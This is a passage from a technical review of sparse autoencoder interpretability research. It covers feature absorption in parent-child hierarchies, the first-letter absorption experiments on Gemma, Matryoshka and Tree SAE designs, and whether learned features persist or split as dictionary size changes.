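In some theorems, the parent feature breaks the condition. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2022) learns features from many prediction tasks and requires, for each feature, a set of tasks that together use every other feature but not that one. If every task that uses the child also uses the parent, no such set exists for the parent.

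### The child's direction is not unique

In the linear model, a hierarchy leaves the child's direction undetermined. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give an identity that shows why. If $i$ is the parent and $j$ the child, then for any number $t$,

$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + t z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - t a_i).$$

The terms containing $t$ cancel, so both sides are the same activation. If $t$ is positive, both new feature values are non-negative and are non-zero on exactly the same tokens as before. An SAE latent could therefore be active on every comma and nowhere else, and still have the wrong direction for commas. With perpendicular directions of length 1 and $t = 0.5$, the error is about 27 degrees. This is why Peng and colleagues' recovery theorem for hierarchies guarantees that latents are active on the right inputs, but not that the child latents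 have the right directions.

The same algebra applies to a feature that is always active, but a few tokens without that feature would resolve the ambiguity. Tokens without the parent do not resolve it for a child feature, because the child is absent from them too.

As with an always-active feature, independence could still identify the correct direction if the two features' strengths vary independently on tokens that contain the child. The usual SAE loss does not measure this independence.

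### Why training merges a child with its parent

The sparsity penalty depends on $t$, but it is lower for wrong values. Suppose the parent and child have perpendicular directions of length 1, and each has value 1 when active, so the activation on a comma is $a_i + a_j$. As in the earlier example of two features that are usually active together, the L1 penalty is 2 with separate latents and $\sqrt{2}$ with a single latent halfway between them. On other punctuation, the SAE uses the parent latent, and the penalty is 1 in both cases.

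A child feature never occurs without its parent, and the parent keeps a latent of its own, so merging the parent's direction into the child's latent does not increase reconstruction error. A latent for commas then also carries the punctuation direction, and the punctuation latent is inactive on commas. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. When two features merely tend to occur together, a merged latent is a poor fit for tokens that contain only one of them.

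They prove that the sparsity loss falls steadily as absorption increases. Their proof uses a family of SAEs with a parameter $\delta$, which runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption) and corresponds to $-t$ in the identity. The child latent's decoder direction is $a_j + \delta a_i$. The parent latent's encoder weights are $a_i - \delta a_j$, so its value on a child token is $1 - \delta$. The reconstruction on that token is

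$$(1-\delta)\,a_i + (a_j + \delta a_i) = a_i + a_j,$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. If a share $p_{11}$ of tokens contains both features and a share $p_{10}$ contains only the parent, the average sparsity loss is

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}.$$

With 5% of tokens containing both and 20% only the parent, it falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

The proof lets the child's direction grow longer as $\delta$ rises, so it understates the loss under absorption for an SAE whose directions have length 1. The table gives the loss on a child token in both cases.

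| $\delta$ | Value of parent latent | L1 cost in the proof | L1 cost with directions of length 1 | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.62 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |

The L1 penalty falls throughout as absorption goes from partial to complete. The number of active latents falls only when absorption is complete, so partial absorption doesn't improve sparsity as measured by a method that counts active latents.

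The argument also depends on fixed strengths. If strengths vary, the parent latent's value on a child token is $z_i - \delta z_j$. Because this value cannot be negative, exact reconstruction requires $\delta$ to be no larger than the smallest ratio of the parent's strength to the child's. If the comma feature is never more than twice as strong as the punctuation feature, $\delta$ can reach 0.5 with no reconstruction error. Peng and colleagues assume that the child can be many times stronger than the parent, so any absorption causes some error.

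SAEs tolerate some error. When Chanin and colleagues varied the parent's strength in planted data, the parent latent's value on a typical child token fell to 0.22 instead of zero. Some absorption also remained when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time. In that experiment the supports no longer prevented recovery, so the training objective caused the distortion.

Training does not always reach the merged solution. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) cites a proof that merging is optimal for two nested features with exact sparse coding, but reports neither merged latents nor full recovery in 3,500 SAEs trained on larger planted hierarchies.

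### The first-letter experiment

Chanin and colleagues used spelling to look for absorption in real language models, because the correct labels are known. The word "short" always starts with S, so a feature for "short" would be a child of a feature for "starts with S". Their prompts gave a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ended with a new word whose first letter the model had to give. They recorded the activation on that word.

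For each letter, they first trained a linear probe, a classifier that predicts from the activation whether the word starts with that letter. The probe's weights give a direction for the letter. They took the latent whose encoder weights were most similar to this direction as the candidate for the parent. Choosing the latent that best classified the words on its own gave similar results.

In one SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, the candidate latent for S had an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of S-words it detects, and a perfect score is 1. The S latent was active on most S-words but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word was active instead. The "short" latent had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S latent's similarity. But it activated about five times as strongly on "short"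 as the S latent did on other words, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

Setting the "short" latent to zero hurt the model's spelling of the word far more than removing any other latent did. But it had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the S direction from the latent, so the model was using the latent's S component to spell the word.

To measure how common this is, they scored each letter in four steps:

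1. Find the letter's main latents. Start with the best single latent and add another only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. This allows for ordinary feature splitting, such as separate latents for capital and lower-case L.
2. Collect the words on which all the main latents are inactive but the probe identifies the letter correctly.
3. For each of these words, estimate how much removing each latent would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter over the others.
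4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe identifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues measured it on Gemma Scope, Google's open collection of SAEs for Gemma, using dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They also trained their own SAEs on early layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including TopK SAEs for Llama. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0, and showed no clear pattern across layers. The test works only up to layer 17 of Gemma, because after that the model has copied the letter to the position where it outputs its answer.

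Chanin and colleagues consider the rate an underestimate because it misses words where the parent latent is merely weaker than usual and words where several latents share the parent's direction. But the test could also overcount, since about one in nine random directions in Gemma's activation space would pass the threshold of 0.025. The score therefore relies mainly on the removal step. Removing a "short" latent removes everything it contributes about the word, including the word's meaning, and the general score does not repeat the check that isolated the S direction.

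*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, revised the measure to work at every layer and detect both partial and shared absorption. According to *AbsTopK* (2025), the revised version keeps the 0.025 threshold and also requires the fraction of the projection onto the probe to be at least 0.4. *Feature Hedging* (2025) also reports a separate score for parent latents that stay active but become weaker.

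*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports an absorption rate of 0.49, measured with SAEBench, for a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. A researcher who used such an SAE's latent for words starting with S to find those words would miss a large share of them.

### Whether the hierarchy is in the model, the text or the labels

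The hierarchy in the spelling test comes from the labels, since "short" starts with S by definition. The model might represent "short" with separate features for the word and for starting with S. Or it might use a single feature for "short" whose direction already includes an S component, and have an S feature that is active only on other words. If the strengths are fixed, both arrangements produce identical activations, by the identity. In the second arrangement, the "absorbed" dictionary would be correct.

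The removal experiment shows that the model uses the S component of "short". Both arrangements predict this, so the experiment does not decide between them. A better test would be whether the S component and the rest of the word's representation can vary separately. If spelling prompts strengthened the S component without changing the rest, a single fixed direction could not represent both.

A hierarchy can also be specific to one text collection. If a footballer's name appears only in match reports, a feature for the name is a child of a feature for sport. Adding one news story about the footballer's divorce might end the hierarchy, even though the language model is unchanged. Recovery depends on whether such exceptions occur in the training activations often enough for the method to use them.

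At least some of the holes in parent latents come from the SAE. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a four-layer model of simple children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent was active on "she", "girl" and female names, including "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was inactive on "Lily", which had its own latent. Both SAEs were trained on the same model, so the exception for "Lily" came from the larger SAE.

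Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, tested whether SAE dictionaries reflect real families of concepts. They took families such as fruit, with children such as apple and banana, from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Their theory uses "absorption" for the reverse process, in which a parent latent replaces its children. Each child direction is a shared direction plus its own perpendicular part of length $\alpha$. If $k$ children are active and each active latent costs $\lambda$, coding them separately costs $\lambda k$. Using only the shared direction costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 k$, so it is cheaper when

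$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

When only one child feature is active, using the shared direction never lowers the sparsity penalty. A result about this kind of absorption therefore may not apply to the first-letter test, where the child feature replaces the parent.

For TopK SAEs on Pythia-160m, Zhang and colleagues compared how closely the dictionary matched each family's shared direction with how closely it matched the children's directions. Across families they had not used to design the test, the difference followed the predicted ordering, with rank correlations of −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. Groups of unrelated words did not reproduce these correlations, so grouping and labelling words does not by itself explain them. But the random groups did not match the real ones on word frequency and similarity of wording at the same time. The layer 6 test also used each family's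 average as its shared direction, and that average exists whether or not the model has a separate parent feature. Adding the parent direction to the model's activations changed its output by the same median amount as adding a child direction.

Co-occurrence between latents is also weak evidence of a meaningful hierarchy. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found a latent for time expressions, such as "today" and "morning", that was weakly active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was active. Another latent, active on 20% of tokens with no clear meaning, looked like the parent of many unrelated latents. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the directions of both latents to align with a probe for the child's concept.

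This requirement helps find hierarchies that make sense to people, but the uniqueness theorems do not depend on what the features mean. If a political feature always occurred with an unrelated dense feature, the political feature's direction would be just as ambiguous as a comma feature's.

### SAEs designed for hierarchies

If absorption comes from the training objective, changing the objective should reduce it. Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, for this purpose. It orders its latents and trains several nested dictionaries at once. Each must rebuild the activation using only its own latents:

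$$\text{loss} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. In their main experiment, $m$ took five values from 2,048 to 65,536.

Suppose the smallest dictionary contains a punctuation latent but no comma latent. On a comma, the activation is again $a_i + a_j$. If the punctuation latent is active with value 1, the smallest dictionary misses only $a_j$, and the squared error is 1. If the latent is inactive, the error is 2. Absorption does not increase the loss in an ordinary SAE, but here it adds 1 on every comma. This protection against absorption depends on the order of the latents. If both are in the smallest dictionary, the nested losses do nothing to prevent the comma latent from absorbing the punctuation direction.

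On Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 at an L0 of 40, compared with 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. However, the Matryoshka SAE reconstructed activations slightly less well, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs and also found that Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption.

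Both SAEs were trained on the same activations and had the same dictionary size and L0, so most of the measured absorption came from the ordinary objective. The activations allow a dictionary in which first-letter latents have few exceptions. This does not prove that the model has first-letter features, because the nested losses reward any broad direction that helps reconstruct many tokens.

Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE assigns each child latent to a parent and allows the child to be active only when the parent is. It also trains each level of the tree to reconstruct the activation together with the levels above it. They tested it on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 latents and L0 values from 32 to 80. Its absorption rates were close to those of Matryoshka SAEs and lower than those of TopK SAEs. Since Matryoshka SAEs don't have the activation rule, the nested reconstruction is probably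 responsible for most of the improvement over TopK SAEs. The rule also left the Tree SAE with more latents that were never active.

The same comparison included a Matching Pursuit SAE, which selects latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. Other researchers had proposed this design for learning hierarchies, but it had more absorption than an ordinary TopK SAE, possibly because a merged latent matches $a_i + a_j$ perfectly. A method that always takes the best match would choose the merged latent first, leaving nothing for the parent latent to explain.

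*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the absorption test from first letters to families of concepts. A low score on any such test would still leave the child's direction uncertain, because the tests check whether the parent latent is active when it should be, and many child directions satisfy the identity even when the parent latent is active. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nested training does not guarantee the same features across runs or sparsity levels.

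Nested losses favour one value of $t$. If the smallest dictionary contains only the parent latent, with the correct direction, that latent's best value on a child token is the activation's full component along the parent direction. The child latent then supplies only the part perpendicular to the parent, which is the correct child direction if the true directions are perpendicular but is wrong by about 17 degrees if their cosine similarity is 0.3. Plascencia cites a study by Park and colleagues that found perpendicular structure among hierarchically related concepts in language models, so assuming perpendicular directions may often be reasonable, but the nested loss would produce perpendicular child latents even if the true directions were not perpendicular.

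## Do the features change with dictionary size or training data?

If a language model builds its activations from a fixed set of features, a larger dictionary should keep the features that a smaller one found and add new ones. Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both sets of texts. But a larger dictionary often replaces a broad latent from a smaller one with several narrower latents, which researchers call feature splitting. Shi and colleagues distinguish this from absorption because splitting divides the whole concept among several latents.

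*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) first reported splitting, in SAEs trained on a one-layer transformer. With 512 latents, one latent was active on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 latents there were three, and with 16,384 there were many more. Of the three, one was more active on letters, one was more active on digits, and one was active on base64 that encodes ordinary text. At least the digit latent reflects something the model can use, because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a number is never followed by another number. The digit latent predicts further digits much less strongly than the letter latent does.

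Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of true features, many of them in clusters with similar directions. A smaller dictionary would represent the same features with fewer, less specific latents, so choosing the right size would matter less than it seems. But when they traced latents for mathematical and scientific text across three dictionary sizes, some latents merged as well as split from one size to the next. This merging does not fit the idea that larger dictionaries only divide concepts more finely.

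### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find a list of features that is unique, complete and atomic (no feature is made up of others). They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and also used two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

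Their first method, stitching, adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and checks whether the reconstruction improves. This is possible because an SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its latents. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and now counts it twice, and they call the added latent a reconstruction latent.

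The cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionary predicted fairly well whether adding the latent to the smaller SAE would reduce its error. In GPT-2, latents with a similarity below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and those above 0.7 tended to increase it. In Gemma, the threshold was 0.4. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, or 43%, were novel compared with the smallest. Adding all of them to the smaller SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10%. One of these latents was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours had a similarity of about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 22% higher on tokens where this latent was active than on other tokens, while the larger SAE's was 13% higher.

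Reconstruction latents cannot simply be added, so Leask and colleagues swapped them. They grouped latents by linking every pair whose similarity exceeded the threshold, then replaced each group's small-dictionary latents with its large-dictionary ones. The swaps almost always lowered the L0. They could move step by step from the 768-latent SAE to one with 12,288 latents by adding novel latents and then swapping groups.

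Some of the groups were simple splits, with one latent from the smaller SAE and two from the larger. In others, a latent from the larger SAE resembled several from the smaller one, so it looked like a combination of them. Bricken and colleagues had also seen this merging.

The novel latents are good evidence that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. Retraining explains little of the 43%, because SAEs of equal size matched on 94% of latents by the same measure. But a dictionary of 768 latents must be incomplete if the model has more than 768 features, so the result cannot show that every larger dictionary would be incomplete too.

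### Taking latents apart

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE learned 2,304 directions, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to represent each original latent. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

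The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions. Four directions chosen from 2,304 random ones would explain less than 10% of a random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so the latents clearly share parts. A trained meta-SAE would do somewhat better than random directions even on random data, because training fits its directions to the sample. Almost half the variance remains unexplained, so a typical latent is not just a sum of four meta-latents.

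They also checked whether the decompositions made sense. They gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and asked it to pick that latent's description from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The test is fairly easy, because the four wrong options described random latents. The meta-latent descriptions were also based partly on the latents that used them, including the one GPT-4o-mini had to identify, although about 85 latents used each meta-latent on average.

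The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. They conclude that many latents in large dictionaries are combinations of latents from smaller ones, and that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of atomic features. They recommend choosing the size that suits the task.

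They attribute this to the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and shape, uses two of them to represent a blue square, while a dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, uses one. A large enough SAE can therefore reduce its L0 by learning "blue square" in place of "blue" and "square".

However, if the true features for Einstein and for other scientists have similar directions, a meta-SAE will find a common component even though each feature is atomic. Bricken and colleagues expected true features with similar effects on the model's output to cluster in this way.

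### A theory in which common features persist

Peng and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They assume that atomic features exist and ask what dictionaries of different sizes should then look like.

Their first theorem concerns exact reconstruction when $K$ features are active at a time, every combination of $K$ features occurs, and their strengths vary freely. No dictionary whose directions are well enough separated can rebuild the activations with fewer than $K$ active latents. Any dictionary with fewer latents than there are features must sometimes use at least $2K$ at once. The theorem does not cover dictionaries that have more latents than there are features and use $K$ or more at a time, so it does not rule out feature splitting in oversized dictionaries.

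The second theorem, which they call the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small and fit only approximately. It has five conditions:

- Every activation contains exactly $K$ features, and the SAE may use $K$ latents.
- No feature always accompanies another. Whenever one is active, there is at least some fixed chance that the other is absent.
- The strengths of the active features vary over their whole range, with no combination of strengths excluded or overwhelmingly common.
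- In both the true and the learned dictionary, no small group of directions comes close to cancelling out.
- Training gets within a constant factor of the lowest possible error.

Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, with features numbered from the most to the least common. A dictionary of $m$ latents then recovers every feature for which

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j,$$

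where $C$ does not depend on $m$. The sum is the total frequency of the features for which the dictionary has no room. As the dictionary grows, the sum shrinks and more features pass the test, starting with the commonest.

For example, someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every morning might invent one word for the pair. To describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word meaning "without the pavement". If they instead had one word for "tree" and another for "pavement", their vocabulary would be no larger, and they could describe a lone tree with one word instead of two. This argument works only if trees and pavements also appear separately, so the second condition is necessary.

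The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall as $1/i^2$, the sum is roughly proportional to $1/m$, so the number of guaranteed features grows only as $\sqrt{m}$. For 4,096 latents, that would be 64 features if $C$ were 1, and $C$ could be much larger. If frequencies fall more slowly than $1/i$, the theorem guarantees almost nothing. Word frequencies in text fall at roughly $1/i$, but nobody knows how fast feature frequencies fall.

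A third theorem extends the principle to hierarchies, although it leaves the directions of the child latents undetermined.

### Three predictions tested on embedding models

Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which each turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million of these vectors, raising $k$ from 32 for the smallest dictionaries to 128 for the two largest.

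The first prediction is that many latents in a small dictionary reappear in all larger ones. Peng and colleagues paired latents one to one and called a direction persistent if it had a partner in every larger dictionary with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In dictionaries of 4,096 latents, 72.6% of Gemini directions and 69.4% of Nemotron directions were persistent. When they compared latents by the correlation between their values, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

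The share was lower at the other sizes for which they give exact figures. The last column below shows the results after they retrained the smaller dictionary with $k = 128$ and compared it with the same larger dictionaries.

| Model | Latents | Original $k$ | Persistent directions | Persistent with $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 512 | 32 | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| | 4,096 | 32 | 72.6% | 58.7% |
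| | 32,768 | 64 | 48.5% | 39.3% |
| Nemotron | 512 | 32 | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| | 4,096 | 32 | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| | 32,768 | 64 | 38.9% | 41.5% |

The theory predicts that the number of persistent features will grow, not that their share will stay constant, and the number does grow (from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881 for Gemini). Some of the losses are unrelated to size, since two Gemini dictionaries of 4,096 latents that differed only in their random initialization matched on just 87% of directions.

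Persistent latents were usually more common than non-persistent ones, as the theory predicts. In a Gemini dictionary of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent is more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about four times out of five. But training also adjusts a common latent using many more examples, so its direction might be more reproducible even if it matched no atomic feature.

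In a simulation, Peng and colleagues planted 4,096 features, with no noise and exactly eight features active in every input, and trained SAEs with the correct $k$. With one typical distribution of feature frequencies, 94–96% of latents persisted by the correlation measure, even at a stricter threshold of 0.8. The 70% found in real dictionaries is far below what the theory's own model produces under these good conditions. The gap does not refute the theory, because the simulated data were idealized.

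The second prediction is that dictionaries trained on different texts share features. All the SAEs had 16,384 latents. One was trained on the full collection, one on the datasets with Wikipedia material, one on the datasets without it, and two on the separate parts of a random split of the datasets. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs. For principal components, at most 15% matched, with a median of 1%. Latents that were common in both collections were much more likely to match.

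This comparison makes it unlikely that the overlap comes only from similar variances and correlations across the collections, since PCA uses exactly those. PCA is still a lenient baseline because components with nearly equal variances can rotate among themselves after a small change in the data, so its directions would be unstable even if the collections were very similar. A stricter control would train SAEs on Gaussian data with each collection's covariances. The pairs that include the full collection also share training texts.

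The third prediction is that a large enough dictionary contains both parent and child features. Peng and colleagues tested this on three hierarchies: the first letters of 200,000 words, cities grouped by country and continent, and a classification of about 123,000 species. For each category, they chose the best latent on half of the data and measured its F1 score on the other half. At every level of each hierarchy, the average score was highest for dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

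In some cases the parent disappeared at middle sizes and came back. The table shows how often the best Gemini latent for words starting with A was active on four groups of those words.

| Latents | $k$ | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle dictionary size, separate latents had replaced the general latent on words starting with ab-, ap- and as-. A researcher who tested no larger dictionary would have concluded that the general latent had split permanently.

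Peng and colleagues explain the pattern with a family of three features: pet, cat and dog. With one latent for the family, the best direction is mostly "pet" with a little "cat" and "dog", and the latent is active on every pet. With two latents, the best directions are "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and neither latent is active on every pet. With three latents, the SAE can represent pet, cat and dog separately. Separate latents require two to be active per animal, while the mixed latents require only one, so a tight limit on active latents can make the SAE keep the mixed latents however large the dictionary is.

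The limit on active latents seems to matter more than dictionary size. When Peng and colleagues also gave the smaller dictionaries $k = 128$, the dip in the middle disappeared. They suggest that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. If so, the parent returns at 131,072 latents largely because $k$ is higher there.

But the higher $k$ also lowered persistence in five of the six rows of the earlier table, so it did not simply make the small dictionaries more like the large ones. This could be because the larger dictionaries, with 8,192 to 32,768 latents, still had $k = 64$. The theorem assumes the same limit for all sizes, so comparing dictionaries of every size at one value of $k$ would test it more directly.

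### Where the two accounts conflict

The two findings about completeness are compatible. Leask and colleagues find latents in a larger dictionary that have no counterpart in a smaller one, and Peng and colleagues find that most latents in a smaller dictionary have counterparts in larger ones. Both results would occur if a larger dictionary kept the smaller one's features and added new ones.

Two studies disagree about which latents are basic. Leask and colleagues break latents from a large dictionary into parts that resemble latents from a small one. Peng and colleagues do the reverse. They describe a latent from a 4,096-latent dictionary as a mixture of 17 latents from the largest dictionary, including ones for the word "transform", the Transformers films, electrical transformers and the general idea of change. The mixture had a cosine similarity of 0.975 with the original direction. A good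 decomposition alone therefore cannot show which of two dictionaries contains the basic latents.

In the example of colours and shapes, if "blue" and "square" always have the same strengths, the nine-latent dictionary rebuilds every activation exactly, with fewer active latents than the six-latent one. If their strengths vary independently, the activations for blue squares fill part of a plane, but a single latent can only represent points on a line. The first theorem of Peng and colleagues rules out the nine-latent dictionary for this reason. Whether large dictionaries find atoms or combinations could therefore depend on how freely feature strengths vary in real activations. A better test would measure this, which neither study does.

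The limit on active latents may also explain part of the disagreement. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs had an average L0 between 35 and 44 at every size, although the largest dictionary was 128 times as big as the smallest. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results suggest that such values are too low for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and that a low L0 makes latents mix features. GPT-2 Small may need fewer active latents than those models, but 40 may still be too few. Training a meta-SAE on an equally large dictionary whose L0 is several hundred would show how much of the mixing remains.

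Peng and colleagues found that the median cosine similarity among Gemini latents for words starting with A fell from 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents to 0.008 in one of 131,072. They take this as evidence that mixtures break up into atoms in larger dictionaries. But $k$ also doubled, so the drop could be due to dictionary size, sparsity, or both.

Embeddings also carry different information from language model activations. An embedding summarises a whole text to help find related texts, so topics such as jazz or cheese probably account for much of its content. A token's activation also has to carry information for predicting the next token, such as the current token's position in the sentence. The dense latents and narrow single-token latents found in language models may have no equivalent in embeddings. The 90 million texts also came from the datasets that Nvidia used to fine-tune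 the Nemotron model. Peng and colleagues name activations inside language models as the natural next test, and until someone runs it, the 70% figure applies only to embeddings.

The threshold of 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees, is also a problem because a latent halfway between two perpendicular features has a similarity of 0.707 with each and so counts as a match for either. In the pet example, the two-latent dictionary's "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog" would both count as persistent, though neither latent is an atom, because the three-latent dictionary contains "cat" and "dog". Comparing latent values would not expose the problem, because "pet plus cat" is active on the same inputs as "cat".

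The real latents behave much the same. At 2,048 latents, the one for words starting with ab- was a mixture of 0.85 parts of the "ab-" direction in the largest dictionary and 0.36 parts of the "a-" direction, close enough to pass the 0.7 threshold easily. Persistence at 0.7 therefore shows that dictionaries of different sizes contain similar directions, but not that these directions are free of mixing. The threshold also doesn't mean the same thing in every model, since Leask and colleagues found that Gemma latents were already largely redundant at a similarity of 0.4.

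### Whether splitting ever stops

If the number of true features is finite, splitting should stop once the dictionary is large enough. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares the question of whether it stops to measuring a coastline, whose measured length keeps growing as the ruler gets shorter. The paper tested small networks with 64 hidden neurons on a task with a known structure, which was to determine whether each of three separate groups of four bits contained an odd number of ones. The dictionaries ranged from half to 16 times the size of the hidden layer.

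With an L1 penalty of 0.1 or somewhat more, the estimated number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01 it kept growing at every size tested, and with a penalty of 10 the features vanished. Whether the estimate levels off therefore depends on a setting that researchers cannot calibrate in a language model without already knowing the number of features. The weaker sparsity penalty produced more splitting, which is surprising because the results on $k$ went the other way. Two different failures may both look like splitting. A weak penalty may let an SAE use spare latents freely, while a tight limit on active latents may force it to combine features.

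The ordinary training objective can also favor endless splitting. Shi and colleagues describe a distribution on which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two. For example, suppose two features with perpendicular directions are often active together, in varying proportions. If each has its own latent, the L1 penalty for using both is up to 1.41 times the activation's length. Among 1,000 random directions in the plane they span, one will almost always lie within a degree or two of the activation, so a single latent can reconstruct it almost perfectly with a penalty equal to its length. Free variation in the features' strengths does not prevent splitting here, because the dictionary has enough latents to approximate every proportion. The theorem about exact reconstruction does not apply to such close approximations.

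*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning necessarily splits hierarchies, so splitting is not evidence that networks lack them. This is hard to reconcile with the prediction that large dictionaries regain their parent latents. Different assumptions about sparsity may explain the conflict. Peng and colleagues let the SAE activate one latent for the parent and another for the child without extra penalty, while an objective that penalizes each active latent favours merging the two. On either account, researchers can infer little from a split latent about whether the model has the broad feature.

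### Uniqueness up to splitting

One response is to count splitting among the harmless ambiguities, along with order and scale. Chen and colleagues build it into their definition of identifiability. Let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be the true directions and $b_1, \dots, b_{n'}$ those of any other dictionary that fits the same data and satisfies the same conditions. The features are identifiable if the $b_j$ can be sorted into $n$ separate groups $G_1, \dots, G_n$ such that, up to scale and a small error,

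$$a_i \approx \sum_{j \in G_i} \omega_j\, b_j, \qquad \omega_j \ge 0.$$

Each true direction is then a weighted sum of the directions in its own group. If every group has one member, the two dictionaries are the same apart from order and scale. If a group has more than one, that feature is split across several directions in the other dictionary. Every qualifying dictionary has at least $n$ directions, so the true dictionary is the smallest.

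On this view, a larger dictionary with narrower latents need not contradict a smaller one. A researcher who could find the groups could rebuild the broad features from the narrow latents. The theorem shows that the groups exist but not how to find them in a trained SAE. The connected groups used in stitching are a rough practical substitute.

The merged latents are a problem for this view. Each direction in the other dictionary belongs to only one group, so it can be a piece of one feature but not a combination of two. If the smaller dictionary's latents are close to true features, this conflicts with the merging that Bricken and colleagues saw and with the latents that Leask and colleagues found to resemble several from the smaller dictionary. Either the smaller dictionary's latents are themselves mixtures, the activations break one of the theorem's conditions, or training does not reach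 a dictionary to which the theorem applies.

The last possibility is serious because the other dictionary must meet all of the theorem's conditions, including nearly perpendicular directions and rare co-occurrence. When features split in real SAEs, the resulting latents often have similar directions, as Bricken and colleagues found for the base64 cluster. A dictionary that contains such a cluster does not meet the conditions, so the theorem does not establish how it relates to the true features.

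The theorem doesn't apply to the colours and shapes with either dictionary. In the six-latent dictionary, a third of blue objects are squares if all combinations are equally common, but the theorem requires co-occurrence far below $1/\sqrt{6}$, or 0.41. In the nine-latent dictionary, no two latents are ever active together, but "blue square" and "blue circle" share the blue direction, so their cosine similarity is 0.5 if the six colour and shape directions are perpendicular and equally strong. Chen and colleagues' result therefore can't be used to choose between "blue" and "blue square", the point on which Leask and colleagues differ from Peng and colleagues.

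## Do two training runs find the same features?

Dictionaries of different sizes can differ partly because each training run starts from different random weights. A more basic test is to change only the seed, the number that determines those starting weights. If the activations have only one sparse decomposition and training finds it, two runs should learn the same latents in a different order.

### How to match latents

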